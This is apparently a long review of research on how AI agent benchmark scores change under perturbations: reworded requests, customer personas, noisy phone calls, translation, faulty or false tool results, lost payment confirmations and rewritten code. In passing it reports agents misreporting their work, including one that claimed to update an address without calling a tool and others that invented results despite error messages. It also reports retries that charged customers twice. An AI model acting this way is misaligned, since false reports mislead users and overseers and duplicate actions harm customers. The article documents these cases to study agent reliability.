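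The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all failed the same 51. These tasks can't help rank the ten in an ordinary run, but the 285 are still useful for measuring robustness because a perturbation can lower any of the agents' scores on them.

### Whether graded credit helps

Pass/fail grading can also hide large differences between agents that pass. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query, checks that the time is below a threshold and then discards the number. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks discard a measurement this way.

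They ran four models on 13 of these tasks, three times each, and kept the measurements. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were statistically tied on pass/fail. On one task where every run by these three passed, the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3-fold for the other two. On another, recovering a machine-learning model, the median error ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a nearly 40-fold difference.

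Dong and colleagues propose giving credit for such differences with the formula

score = min(3, max(0, log(J ÷ J_base) ÷ log(J_ref ÷ J_base))).

*J* is the quantity the test measures, such as speed, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is the value that a reference solution achieves. A run that fails the task's basic checks scores 0. Suppose the original query takes 8 seconds, the reference solution takes 2 seconds, and any time below 3 seconds passes. An agent that cuts the time to 1 second makes the query eight times as fast, while the reference makes it four times as fast, so the agent scores log 8 ÷ log 4, or 1.5. If the same agent reaches only 2 seconds under perturbation, its score drops to 1.0, but pass/fail grading would show no loss because both times are below 3 seconds.

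To test the idea more widely, Dong and colleagues counted the statistically distinct groups among the top ten agents (seven for SWE-fficiency) under each kind of grading. The table includes ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests; AlgoTune and SWE-fficiency, in which agents try to speed up code; and MLE-bench, which uses data-science competitions.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups with pass/fail | Groups with graded credit |
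|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

Graded credit helped most on ALE-Bench, where pass/fail could no longer separate the best agents. It made no difference on SWE-fficiency and did slightly worse than pass/fail on MLE-bench. A stricter pass mark was a poor substitute, because 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task when Dong and colleagues required agents to match the winner of each ALE-Bench contest.

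The evidence for Terminal-Bench as a whole is weaker than the differences on single tasks suggest. Graded credit separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail. The extra pair was borderline, and the difference between its two models disappeared when Dong and colleagues compared only passing runs.

Graded scores also vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, an agent's score on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points on average. Much of this variation canceled out across tasks, so the overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. Testers would therefore still need repeated runs and paired comparisons.

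Many tasks have no suitable quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found no discarded quantities in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. In a τ²-bench task, for example, the database either records the return of a water bottle or it doesn't. MCP-Atlas is easier to grade by a quantity because it already computes the coverage of each answer. If a perturbation lowers an answer's coverage from 1.0 to 0.80, the agent still passes, but a paired comparison of coverage would show the drop.

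## Changing the question, the instruction or the user

The correct booking is the same whether a customer asks for a flight in a careful paragraph, a misspelled fragment or a call from a noisy street. Researchers have tested such changes most thoroughly on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on Humanity's Last Exam.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues measured how steadily agents perform on GAIA and on the airline tasks from the original τ-bench. GAIA contains questions for a general assistant that people find easy but that take an agent several steps of web browsing, file reading or calculation. The study used 165 of these questions. Each has one short answer, which the agent must match exactly apart from small differences in format. From τ-bench, the study used only the 26 airline tasks without known errors.

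The first version, from February 2026, covered 14 models and took 500 benchmark runs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*. The final version covers 15, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The protocol calls for five attempts at every unchanged task, followed by runs under three perturbations:

- Rewording: GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.
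- Tool faults: each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, usually a timeout, a server error or a "too many requests" message.
- Structure: the tools used different names and formats. On τ-bench, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives each agent's average robustness over GAIA and τ-bench, and Princeton HAL gives the GAIA scores separately. The table shows the means for the 15 agents, with the τ-bench column calculated by subtraction.

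| Perturbation | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Tool faults | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Structure | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Rewording reduced success the most on both benchmarks. On GAIA, five of the 15 agents lost more than a quarter of their successes. Rabanser and colleagues report that most leading models lost very little on τ-bench. Of the 13 agents listed in Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which seems to predate the final version, nine kept at least 89% of their pass rate and the lowest kept 74%.

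The high scores for tool faults are weaker evidence than they look. In the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the time, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of its calls. Over ten calls, the chance that any fault reaches it is about 19%. One agent's score on GAIA still fell to 0.62, which is hard to explain with faults this rare unless the agent made many calls or gave up at the first error.

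The study also measures whether agents get the same result each time and whether their stated confidence predicts success. If an agent passes a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², so four passes out of five score 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues have since corrected the formula in the February version, which wrongly gave zero to any task with mixed results. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose much more slowly than accuracy, and it barely rose on GAIA.

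### Why rewording did more damage on GAIA

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording a request has a limited effect on τ-bench results because few actions are valid. A reworded request to cancel a flight still leads to the same few tool calls. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and each later step then builds on the misunderstanding.

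If this is right, the same agent should lose more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton's GAIA table doesn't name the agents, but three of its rows match models with their own τ-bench pages: Princeton's *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku*.

| Model | τ-bench pass rate | Robustness to rewording | GAIA pass rate | Robustness to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 62.8% | 0.91 |
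| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.87 | 33.2% | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 1.00 | 12.9% | 0.66 |

All three did lose more on GAIA, but the τ-bench figures come from few attempts. GPT-5.2's percentages correspond to 47 passes out of 78 attempts before rewording and 41 afterwards. This suggests three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, although the paper describes five. The difference of six passes could be due to chance. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect ratio is based on only about 16 passes.

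Apart from the number of valid actions, the two benchmarks also differ in whether the agent can ask about unclear wording. On τ-bench, the reworded text is the customer's request, and the agent can ask the simulated customer what it means. A GAIA agent gets only one message, so it has to guess if the wording is unclear.

Some of the rewordings also changed the question. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the only filter they describe removed versions shorter than ten characters. In one of their examples, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, according to the most recent census data. A reworded version is about the population of Paris according to "recent census data", which gives away the first step and no longer requires the latest census. An agent could find a correct figure from an older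 census and fail the exact-match grader. The airline examples contain similar errors. In one, written under a different setting from the one used for the main results, "3 checked bags" became three bags that the customer has "with me", though an agent can ask whether the customer wants to check them.

On GAIA, the structural perturbation changed the questions as well as the tool results, for example by putting words in lowercase, adding "please" and "thank you" and writing out dates. The agents kept 98% of their performance, so untidy text alone probably doesn't explain the losses from rewording. Structural changes did more harm on τ-bench than on GAIA. Having few valid actions evidently doesn't protect an agent from every kind of change, particularly changes to the tools it has to use.

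The explanation also implies that rewording should do more harm on longer GAIA tasks, where a misunderstanding has more steps to grow. Rabanser and colleagues found no systematic link between difficulty and robustness, but one chart's caption lists rewording as an exception without giving the direction of the link. Their explanation is plausible, but these data can't separate it from the effects of conversation and faulty rewording. In a better test, people would check the reworded versions, and agents would then get a wider or narrower choice of tools on the same tasks.

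### Little evidence on Humanity's Last Exam

No published study appears to have measured how scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) change when someone rewords the questions, reorders the options or adds irrelevant text. This is surprising, because such changes are easy to test. They require no container or simulated customer, and HLE's 2,500 questions are enough to detect fairly small drops in score.

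The number of questions shouldn't be an obstacle either. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes using a language model to reword 53,966 questions from other benchmarks, and the model refused only 31 of them. Checking the reworded questions would be much harder for HLE. In the question about two tokens on a graph, each token moves to a neighbor of the *other* token's point. If a rewording drops the word "other", each token moves to a neighbor of its own point, and the official answer becomes wrong. Often only an expert would notice such a mistake. Reordering the answer options is safer because a program can update the answer key, but it works only for the 24% of questions that are multiple-choice.

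The most closely related studies are poor substitutes. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, an academic test that is older and much easier than Humanity's Last Exam. The models saw each question in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a form that refers to things indirectly. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on the originals, 67.7% on the paraphrases and 59.4% on the indirect versions. With only 100 questions, its gain of nearly nine points from paraphrasing could be chance. The result also doesn't show how a current model would handle reworded graduate-level mathematics.

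GAIA is more similar to HLE with tools, because in both an agent searches the web to find one short answer. The losses on GAIA suggest that rewording HLE questions could also mislead some agents. But the losses may differ in size, because GAIA questions are hard mainly because they take many steps, while HLE questions mainly require expert knowledge.

### Easy and hard customers

In τ²-bench, a tester can change the customer without changing the problem. Barres and colleagues wrote two personas for the telecom tasks. The "easy" customer is a patient 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills who reports back in detail on each instruction. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who knows little about phones, gets flustered, shares information only when asked and interrupts with anxious questions. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 114 tasks the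 easy persona, the hard persona or no persona.

The four models tested tended to do better with the easy customer than with the hard one. Oddly, when the customer had no persona, they did about as well as with the hard customer, or worse. One possible reason is that the simulator's general instructions already tell every customer to reveal information gradually and act only on request. A customer without a persona therefore volunteers little, like the librarian, while the office administrator's detailed reports leave the agent with less to do.

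Differences between the tasks could also explain the result. Each task had only one persona, so the three groups contain different phone problems, with about 38 tasks in each if the split was even. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference between two groups that size is about 11 points. The pattern recurred across all four models, but they faced the same tasks with the same personas, so this is only weak evidence that the personas caused it. Running every task with all three personas would remove the problem.

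Even the hard customer is easier to help than many real ones. The librarian may panic about a setting, but the simulator can change it with a working tool instead of searching through menus. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice. The best agents also solve nearly all the telecom tasks, so if testers have kept the original personas, the hard customer can make these agents fail at most about one task in 114. Real customers also ramble and contradict themselves, so AgentNoiseBench adds noise to users' messages.

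### Noise, accents and interruptions

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 of the shop, airline and telecom tasks into phone calls. A language model writes the customer's words, a speech program reads them aloud, and the agent listens and speaks in real time. The grader still checks the final state of the database or the customer's phone. Ray and colleagues tested voice systems that Google, OpenAI and xAI released between December 2025 and February 2026.

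In the "clean" condition, customers have American accents and wait their turn to speak, and the only distortion comes from an ordinary phone line. In the "realistic" condition, they have varied accents and call from noisy places over a connection that drops about 2% of the sound. They also interrupt, cough, say "mm-hmm" and talk to other people in the room. In one call, a customer exchanging a jigsaw puzzle said "Give me a moment" to someone else, and the agent stopped to answer, "Sure, take your time."

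Across all tasks, the score of Google's agent fell from 31% to 26%, OpenAI's from 49% to 35% and xAI's from 51% to 38%, so their robustness was about 0.83, 0.72 and 0.76. Ray and colleagues added the changes one at a time on the shop tasks to see which ones mattered.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise and a poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% |
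| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and stray sounds | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

With accents, xAI's agent scored 18 points lower and Google's only one point lower. A company choosing between the two couldn't see this from their clean scores, which differ by three points. The accents are synthetic, however, so the agents might do better or worse with real speakers. Small differences in the table are unreliable because there are only 114 shop tasks. For example, interruptions probably don't help xAI's agent, even though its score rose by four points. The overall drop from clean to realistic calls is more certain, because it was statistically significant for all three agents when Ray and colleagues ran the shop tasks twice.

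Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and traced most of the failures to the agent rather than the simulated customer. Many calls failed at the start because the agent couldn't get the customer's name or email address right, even when the customer spelled it out, and it could do nothing else without the right account. Other failures had little to do with hearing. One agent told a customer, "I've updated your shipping address", but had not called any tool.

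### Five Asian languages

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated the shop, airline and telecom tasks into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, working in stages so that a drop in performance could be traced to one part of the task. Agents running GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5 each attempted every task three times.

| Setting | What is translated | Mean pass rate |
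|---|---|---|
| English | Nothing | 62% |
| Conversation | The customer's and agent's messages | 61% |
| Tools | The tool descriptions | 55% |
| Everything | Messages, tools, policy and database | 51% |

Changing the language of the conversation lowered scores by only about one point. This is consistent with the small drops from rewording on τ-bench, where the agent also kept the same policy and data. The figure for translated tools is harder to compare because it covers only two of the three agents.

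With everything translated, the pass rate was 58% in Chinese, 51% to 52% in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Filipino, and 45% in Thai. The Chinese rate is about 94% of the English one, and the Thai rate about 73%. The agents failed far more often because they left out a required action or broke a policy rule than because they gave a tool the wrong inputs, which was seldom the cause. Qwen3-235B did best in English on the shop tasks, passing 59%, but it passed only 25% of them with everything translated.

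The simulated customer caused some of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues found that it made critical mistakes in 21% of the English conversations they analyzed, and in up to 31% when everything was in another language. The exact rates are uncertain because a separate language model classified the mistakes, but a less reliable customer will make an agent fail more often in any language.

Native speakers found only four serious errors in about 1,000 translated passages, but a separate check of the shop data found that 2,849 of 14,890 order items had a different product name from the one in the translated catalog. An agent could therefore look for a customer's product under a name that isn't in the catalog. Nguyen and colleagues corrected these names in a later release, but their experiments used the uncorrected data.

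It is unclear how much the mismatched names mattered. All three agents did worst on the shop tasks when everything was translated, as one would expect if the names confused them. But at least one attempt succeeded on 91% of the shop tasks in Vietnamese, which had the most mismatches, and on 85% in Filipino, which had the fewest. Rerunning the experiment on the corrected data would show how much of the loss came from the translation.

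### Whether a new language or medium is still a perturbation

A perturbation has to leave the task solvable and its correct outcome the same. SEATauBench keeps the outcome the same because its software converts the agent's translated inputs back to the original English values before the tools run. A return made in Thai therefore has to produce the same final database as one made in English. To test whether the tasks were still solvable, Nguyen and colleagues counted those that at least one of nine attempts solved. Agents solved 96% of the shop tasks in English and 82% to 91% in the other languages. Nguyen and colleagues also examined 16 tasks that agents had solved only in English and found mostly incomplete repairs, but they couldn't rule out bad translation.

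Even when a translated task meets both conditions, an agent may score lower either because it knows too little Thai or because it knows enough Thai but loses track of a task it could do in English. Only the second is a lack of robustness in the ordinary sense. Translating the conversation lowered scores only slightly, which suggests that these agents understood everyday messages well enough. They may still have found a long policy in Thai harder to follow, so the lower scores with everything translated probably reflect both problems.

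The change from clean to realistic calls in τ-Voice fits the definition more easily, because the agent, the task and the grader stay the same and only the sound and the customer's manner change. A human baseline would help confirm that the tasks remain solvable, since a person would also fail if the line were poor enough.

Moving from text to voice is different because the agent changes too. Ray and colleagues compare their voice agents with GPT-5, which passed 85% of the tasks in text, but none of the voice agents runs GPT-5. A voice agent can also score higher than a different text model. On the telecom tasks, xAI's voice agent passed 58% of clean calls, while GPT-4.1 passed 34% in text. Measuring the effect of speech itself would require testing the same model in both forms, for example by adding speech recognition and a synthetic voice to a text agent.

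## Changing the tools and what they return

An agent can ask a customer to explain something it has misunderstood, but it may not realize that it should check a false number returned by a tool.

### One lookup and its possible faults

Wang and colleagues illustrate tool faults with one lookup in an airline's system. A customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The agent picks a suitable tool from its list, calls it with the reservation number WUNA5K, and gets a record of an economy flight from Chicago to Philadelphia with one bag. To answer correctly, the agent needs the cabin class field, because the free allowance depends partly on it.

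This call can go wrong at any point. The first two examples below are invented, and the rest come from Wang and colleagues.

- Description: the tool list wrongly states that the tool covers only international flights, so the agent never calls it.
- Arguments: the tool now expects `reservationId`, but the list still shows `reservation_id`, so the call fails.
- Execution: the tool returns "Service unavailable" and the error code 503.
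- Result: the cabin class is missing, or the record falsely shows first class and three bags.
- Use: the record is correct but includes a note that passengers on similar routes "can often bring extra baggage without fees", and the agent treats this as a rule.

An announced fault gives the agent an error message, as the 503 does. A silent fault returns something that looks like a normal result, such as the false first-class record. A missing field is between the two, because an agent that knows it needs the cabin class can notice that it's absent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) creates silent faults by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

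### Misleading names and descriptions

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, took 199 single-turn requests from five older tests of tool use and applied 22 kinds of perturbation wherever these fit, producing 3,522 changed requests. They tested 21 models on these requests, nearly all small open models, along with OpenAI's o4-mini. The table groups the perturbations by what they change.

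| Change | Typical drop | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and rewording | Under 5 points | 5 points |
| Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10–20 points | 16 points |
| Misleading names, costs or response times | About 40 points | 33 points |
| An error message after the first call | About 30 points | 28 points |

In the third group, the list includes a wrong tool whose name ends in a word such as "Fast" or "Budget". Models often chose it for its name, even when its description gave a higher cost. The drops were largest when the researchers also abbreviated the correct tool's name.

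Xu and colleagues tried similar changes in much longer tasks, making 67 edits to the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High. One edit falsely described a file reader as limited to certain file types. False descriptions lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. They suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and never returns an error. But they rewrote only 19 descriptions, so the 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks. The other two drops are a net loss of one task each, so chance could explain the difference.

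### Tool noise on τ²-bench

AgentNoiseBench is the most direct test of tool faults on any of the five benchmarks. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues added noise to a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and in VitaBench, which covers deliveries and in-store services. They also added tool noise to a sample of 500 search questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose answers require combining several facts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, some of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, and attempted each task four times. These are the average pass rates over all 25 model settings:

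| Tasks | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Search questions | 36% | – | 29% |

On τ²-bench, tool noise did more harm than user noise in all 25 settings, but on VitaBench the two did about equal harm. Tool noise also changed the ranking of the models on τ²-bench. Qwen3-Max with reasoning led with 87% but fell to 56%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% and took the lead. o3 kept the largest share of its pass rate, falling from 70% to 57%.

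Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and suggest that reasoning models invent explanations for the noise. Their τ²-bench results are slightly more favorable to reasoning. Of the eight models they tested with and without reasoning, six kept a larger share of their pass rate under tool noise when they reasoned.

The kind of fault mattered a great deal. On the shop tasks, the average pass rate was 72% without noise and fell by different amounts with each kind:

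| What the tool returned | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant extra data | 65% |
| A misleading note | 52% |
| False facts | 48% |
| Missing data | 39% |
| An execution error | 32% |

The airline breakdown is less reliable. Its pass rates for misleading tool notes match those for ambiguous customer instructions to within 0.1 points in all 16 settings listed, although the two sets should come from separate experiments. The same results probably appear in both tables by mistake.

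Some tasks may also have become unsolvable. Wang and colleagues tuned the noise against o3 and required that the tasks stay solvable, but they don't describe how they checked this. In the baggage example, an agent could call the tool again after a 503 error. If the second call also failed, and no other tool could return the reservation, the agent could not answer.

### Where information is altered, and how

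In AgentPerturb, from October 2026, Xu and colleagues altered four sources of information for an agent: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, and the tool contract (the tools' names, descriptions, inputs and outputs). They corrupted each source in three ways, by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making existing information false, which gave 12 altered versions of each task. Ten models attempted the original and all the altered versions of 50 tasks, 25 from APEX-Agents and 25 from Toolathlon, a set of long tasks in ordinary software.

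The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. A model that was robust on one set was not necessarily robust on the other. Kimi-K3, for example, lost 2.5% of its score on APEX-Agents but 28.1% on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84.0 to 80.3, while the closely related DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0.

Xu and colleagues found that where information is altered matters more than how. They compared the damage from each combination of source and kind of change across 75 model-task pairs. Changes to the same source, such as removing part of a procedure and making part of it false, tended to hurt the same tasks. There was less overlap when the same kind of change was made to different sources, such as removing part of a procedure and removing part of a tool's description.

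This finding concerns which tasks agents do worse on, but the kind of corruption can still affect how much worse they do. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other combination of source and corruption, including making the same request false. On APEX-Agents, altering procedures did the most damage on average. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent will cope equally well with changes to different sources.

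To see whether agents noticed the changes, Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had completed the original task but failed an altered one. In 27, the agent never expressed any doubt about a value, conclusion or answer. In two it expressed passing doubt, and in one it stated the problem and gave up. It never suspected that anyone had altered its information. The most common first mistake, in 13 cases, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

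The 30 cases are all failures, so they can't show how often agents notice a corrupted value and recover. They also all come from the model with the largest loss on APEX-Agents. Still, they show how a single false value can pass through a long task and reach the final answer without comment.

### Why the scores for tool faults disagree

In the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, agents kept about 97% of their performance under tool faults, but on the shop tasks in AgentNoiseBench, execution errors cut the average pass rate by more than half. Both studies used announced faults, so the difference between announced and silent faults can't fully explain why results vary. The results also depend on how many faults reach the agent and whether retrying works. In the reliability study, the test software retried failed calls, so most faults never reached the agent.

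Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, separated the effect of an error message from that of a lasting fault. They built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools. In one task, a user wants Apple's share price in euros. If the price tool returns an error once, the agent should call it again. If the tool fails every time, the agent should make a new plan using another tool or, if there is none, stop and tell the user. When a fault is silent, the tool returns a false value in the normal format, such as a negative number of items in stock, so the agent must first notice that something is wrong.

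The researchers ran nine models with a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover. The table shows how often the models made a valid recovery after a fault.

| | Fault occurs once | Fault lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Agents usually recovered when they got an error message and a second attempt worked, but usually failed without both. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of the tasks with a single announced fault, close to the 77.0% it completed without faults. This agrees with the near-perfect scores in the reliability study. But it completed only 27.8% of the tasks with a single silent fault.

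*AgentCheck* (2026) also compares the two kinds of fault. Five agents averaged 9.2 passes out of 10 when a tool failed to run properly and 4.8 out of 10 when the tool returned bad data.

Lasting faults could explain why execution errors did so much harm in AgentNoiseBench, but Wang and colleagues don't report whether repeating a call would have worked. If it often would have failed again, their result is closer to the 38% in the table than to the 81%.

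The 30-point drop after one announced error in AgentRobustBench needs another explanation. Every request had a fault at the first call, and the grader scored only the agent's next reply, so an agent that would have recovered one step later got no credit. Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures by one three-billion-parameter model. In 47% of them, the model stopped calling tools, often telling the user to try again later. In the other 53%, it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different inputs. Changing the inputs is a mistake after a timeout, but it seems reasonable after a message that an input is no longer valid.

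*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invent a result even when they can see the error message.

Silent faults may also make a task unsolvable. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may reveal the true value in time, too late or never. If a share price is 30% too low and every available source gives the same wrong price, no agent could find the mistake, so a failure would not measure robustness.

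Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could detect many of the silent faults in *When Tools Fail*, but it often missed them without a warning. On tasks with a single silent fault, it completed 6.8% without the warning and 43.3% with it, although the faults were the same. Adding a warning is an easy improvement, but 43.3% is still far below the 71.3% the model completed without faults.

Larger models may not solve the problem by themselves. Among six open models, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery. This estimate is rough because the models were few and came from different developers. In AgentRobustBench, Qwen3-32B lost 38 points after an error message, more than the 29 points lost by the smaller Qwen3-8B.

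### When only the confirmation is lost

Retrying is the right response to many errors that a tool reports, but it can do harm if the action has already succeeded. Suppose an agent asks a payment system to charge a customer $1,200 for a subscription renewal. The charge goes through, but the connection drops before the system can reply. The agent gets a timeout, just as it would if the charge had never gone through. If it repeats the call, the customer may pay twice.

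Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested this on 12 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging. They ran each attempt in a pair, once normally and once with the confirmation lost, and measured

recovery = pairs in which both runs succeed ÷ pairs in which the normal run succeeds.

The recovery rate leaves out tasks that the agent couldn't do anyway. A run with a duplicate charge or message counts as a failure. Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs, but their recovery rate was 46.7%. The simplest method, which repeats a failed call up to three times, produced a duplicate in 53.3% of trials.

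The commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 succeeded in about 79% of normal runs, but their recovery from a fault depended on when it occurred and how the system handled repeated calls.

| When the fault occurs | How the system responds | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Repeats the call | 78.4% |
| After the action, before the confirmation | Repeats the call | 21.5% |
| After the action, before the confirmation | Repeats the call with a label that some servers recognize | 33.2% |
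| After the action, before the confirmation | Repeats the call with a label that every server recognizes | 97.2% |

The label, called an idempotency key, identifies one intended action, so a server that receives the same key again returns the earlier result instead of making a second charge. The keys helped little at first because only three of the 12 workflows had servers that recognized them.

These figures reflect the scaffold and the servers at least as much as the models. If software repeats every failed call automatically, the model may never assess whether a retry is safe. The rates are also uncertain because the researchers repeated the same 12 workflows. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the 95% range for recovery with simple retries is 3% to 44%. This uncertainty is too small to explain the gain from labels on every server.

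Sah and colleagues also tested checking whether the action had happened before repeating it. On four workflows whose changes have several parts, this raised recovery after a lost confirmation from 43% to 75%. When the fault occurred halfway through the changes, simple retries never succeeded, while checking first led to recovery in 26% of cases. All of those recoveries were in one cloud workflow, where the agent could see which part was finished and complete the rest. In the other workflows, it either couldn't see the half-finished work or couldn't repair it.

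### What this implies for τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas

AgentNoiseBench and the experiment that translated tool descriptions into other languages both perturbed τ²-bench directly. The benchmark's graders should catch most of the damage from silent faults in the shop and airline tasks, because they compare the whole database with the correct one. For example, if a false record shows a first-class booking, the agent may add a free bag that the customer should have paid for, and the customer has no way to notice the error.

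Silent faults should be easier to detect in the telecom tasks. If a tool falsely reports that the SIM card is working, the customer's phone still has no signal, so the agent has a reason to keep looking.

AgentNoiseBench has no category for lost confirmations, but they could cause serious errors on τ²-bench. An airline agent that repeats a $150 payment to a customer would leave the database in the wrong final state. In telecom, a customer who turns airplane mode off, sees a timeout and tries again will turn it back on. A careful agent would ask the customer to check the setting before trying again.

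No published study appears to have perturbed MCP-Atlas directly. The closest work is *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which describes a program that sits between an agent and real MCP servers and can delay calls, drop them, return errors or alter the servers' responses. MCP-Atlas uses the same protocol, so a tester could probably add such a program to the benchmark's harness.

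Temporary faults that return an error would probably have little effect there, because the harness already retries after temporary errors and an agent can make up to 100 calls. False tool descriptions are more worrying, because an agent has little else to go on when choosing tools. Faults that return no error are also more worrying, and they occur in practice. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes servers that wrongly report success, and *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) recommends checking a tool's response even after a successful call.

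In MCP-Atlas's advertising task, one wrong number from a tool could make an agent fail. The correct answer includes three campaigns that tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%. Suppose the database tool returns 12% for one of them, so the agent reports only the other two. The agent would still get full credit for the paper's title and abstract, but probably half credit for each of the three claims about the campaigns. Its coverage would be 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.70, just below the 0.75 it needs to pass.

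This change would be fair only if the agent could find the true rate, for example by repeating the query or opening the campaign's own page. Many MCP-Atlas tasks depend on one record in one database, so a tester would have to add a second source before altering the first. Lost confirmations would be harder to study on MCP-Atlas because its grader checks only the final answer and would miss a duplicate record.

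## Changing the code, the bug report or the machine

A coding agent can usually check its information by running the program, whereas an agent that gets a false number from a tool may have nothing to check it against. A coding agent should therefore cope well with code that looks different but behaves the same.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested this with 14 kinds of automatic rewrite. One of them swaps the two branches of a decision. In the library's lending software, the faulty code might look like this:

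```python
if returned >= due:
    fee = late_fee(book)
else:
    fee = 0
```

The rewrite negates the condition and exchanges the branches:

```python
if not (returned >= due):
    fee = 0
else:
    fee = late_fee(book)
```

Both versions wrongly charge a fee on the due date, and changing `>=` to `>` fixes either one. Other rewrites rename local variables, replace a `for` loop with a longer `while` loop or split a piece of text in two. Some insert code that has no effect. Two of these copy a term from the bug report into an unused line or function, so an agent that searches for the term may end up in the wrong place.

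Preserving behavior is harder in a large project than in a short function. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` is harmless for numbers but reverses the order of joined text, so the rewriting program skips any sum whose types it can't determine. Mahmud and colleagues applied each rewrite wherever it fit in three projects, and none of about 43,000 tests changed its result. They also ran each task's own tests on every rewritten version before giving it to an agent.

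The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, with four models in two scaffolds. The scaffold mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while OpenCode has 13 tools and can pass work to subagents. Each agent attempted every task 20 times with the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, each of which combined three randomly chosen rewrites.

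Using 20 versions once each gives a more precise average than using four versions five times each. For *R* runs in total and *K* runs per version,

variance of the estimated pass rate = (K × σ² + ν) ÷ R.

Here σ² is the variance in the chance of success between versions, and ν is the average variance between runs on the same version. If σ² is 0.02 and ν is 0.14, the standard error over 20 runs is 8.9 points if each run uses a new version and 11.0 points if each version is run five times.

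The table averages the results over the four models.

| Tasks | Scaffold | Pass rate, original code | Drop after rewriting | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
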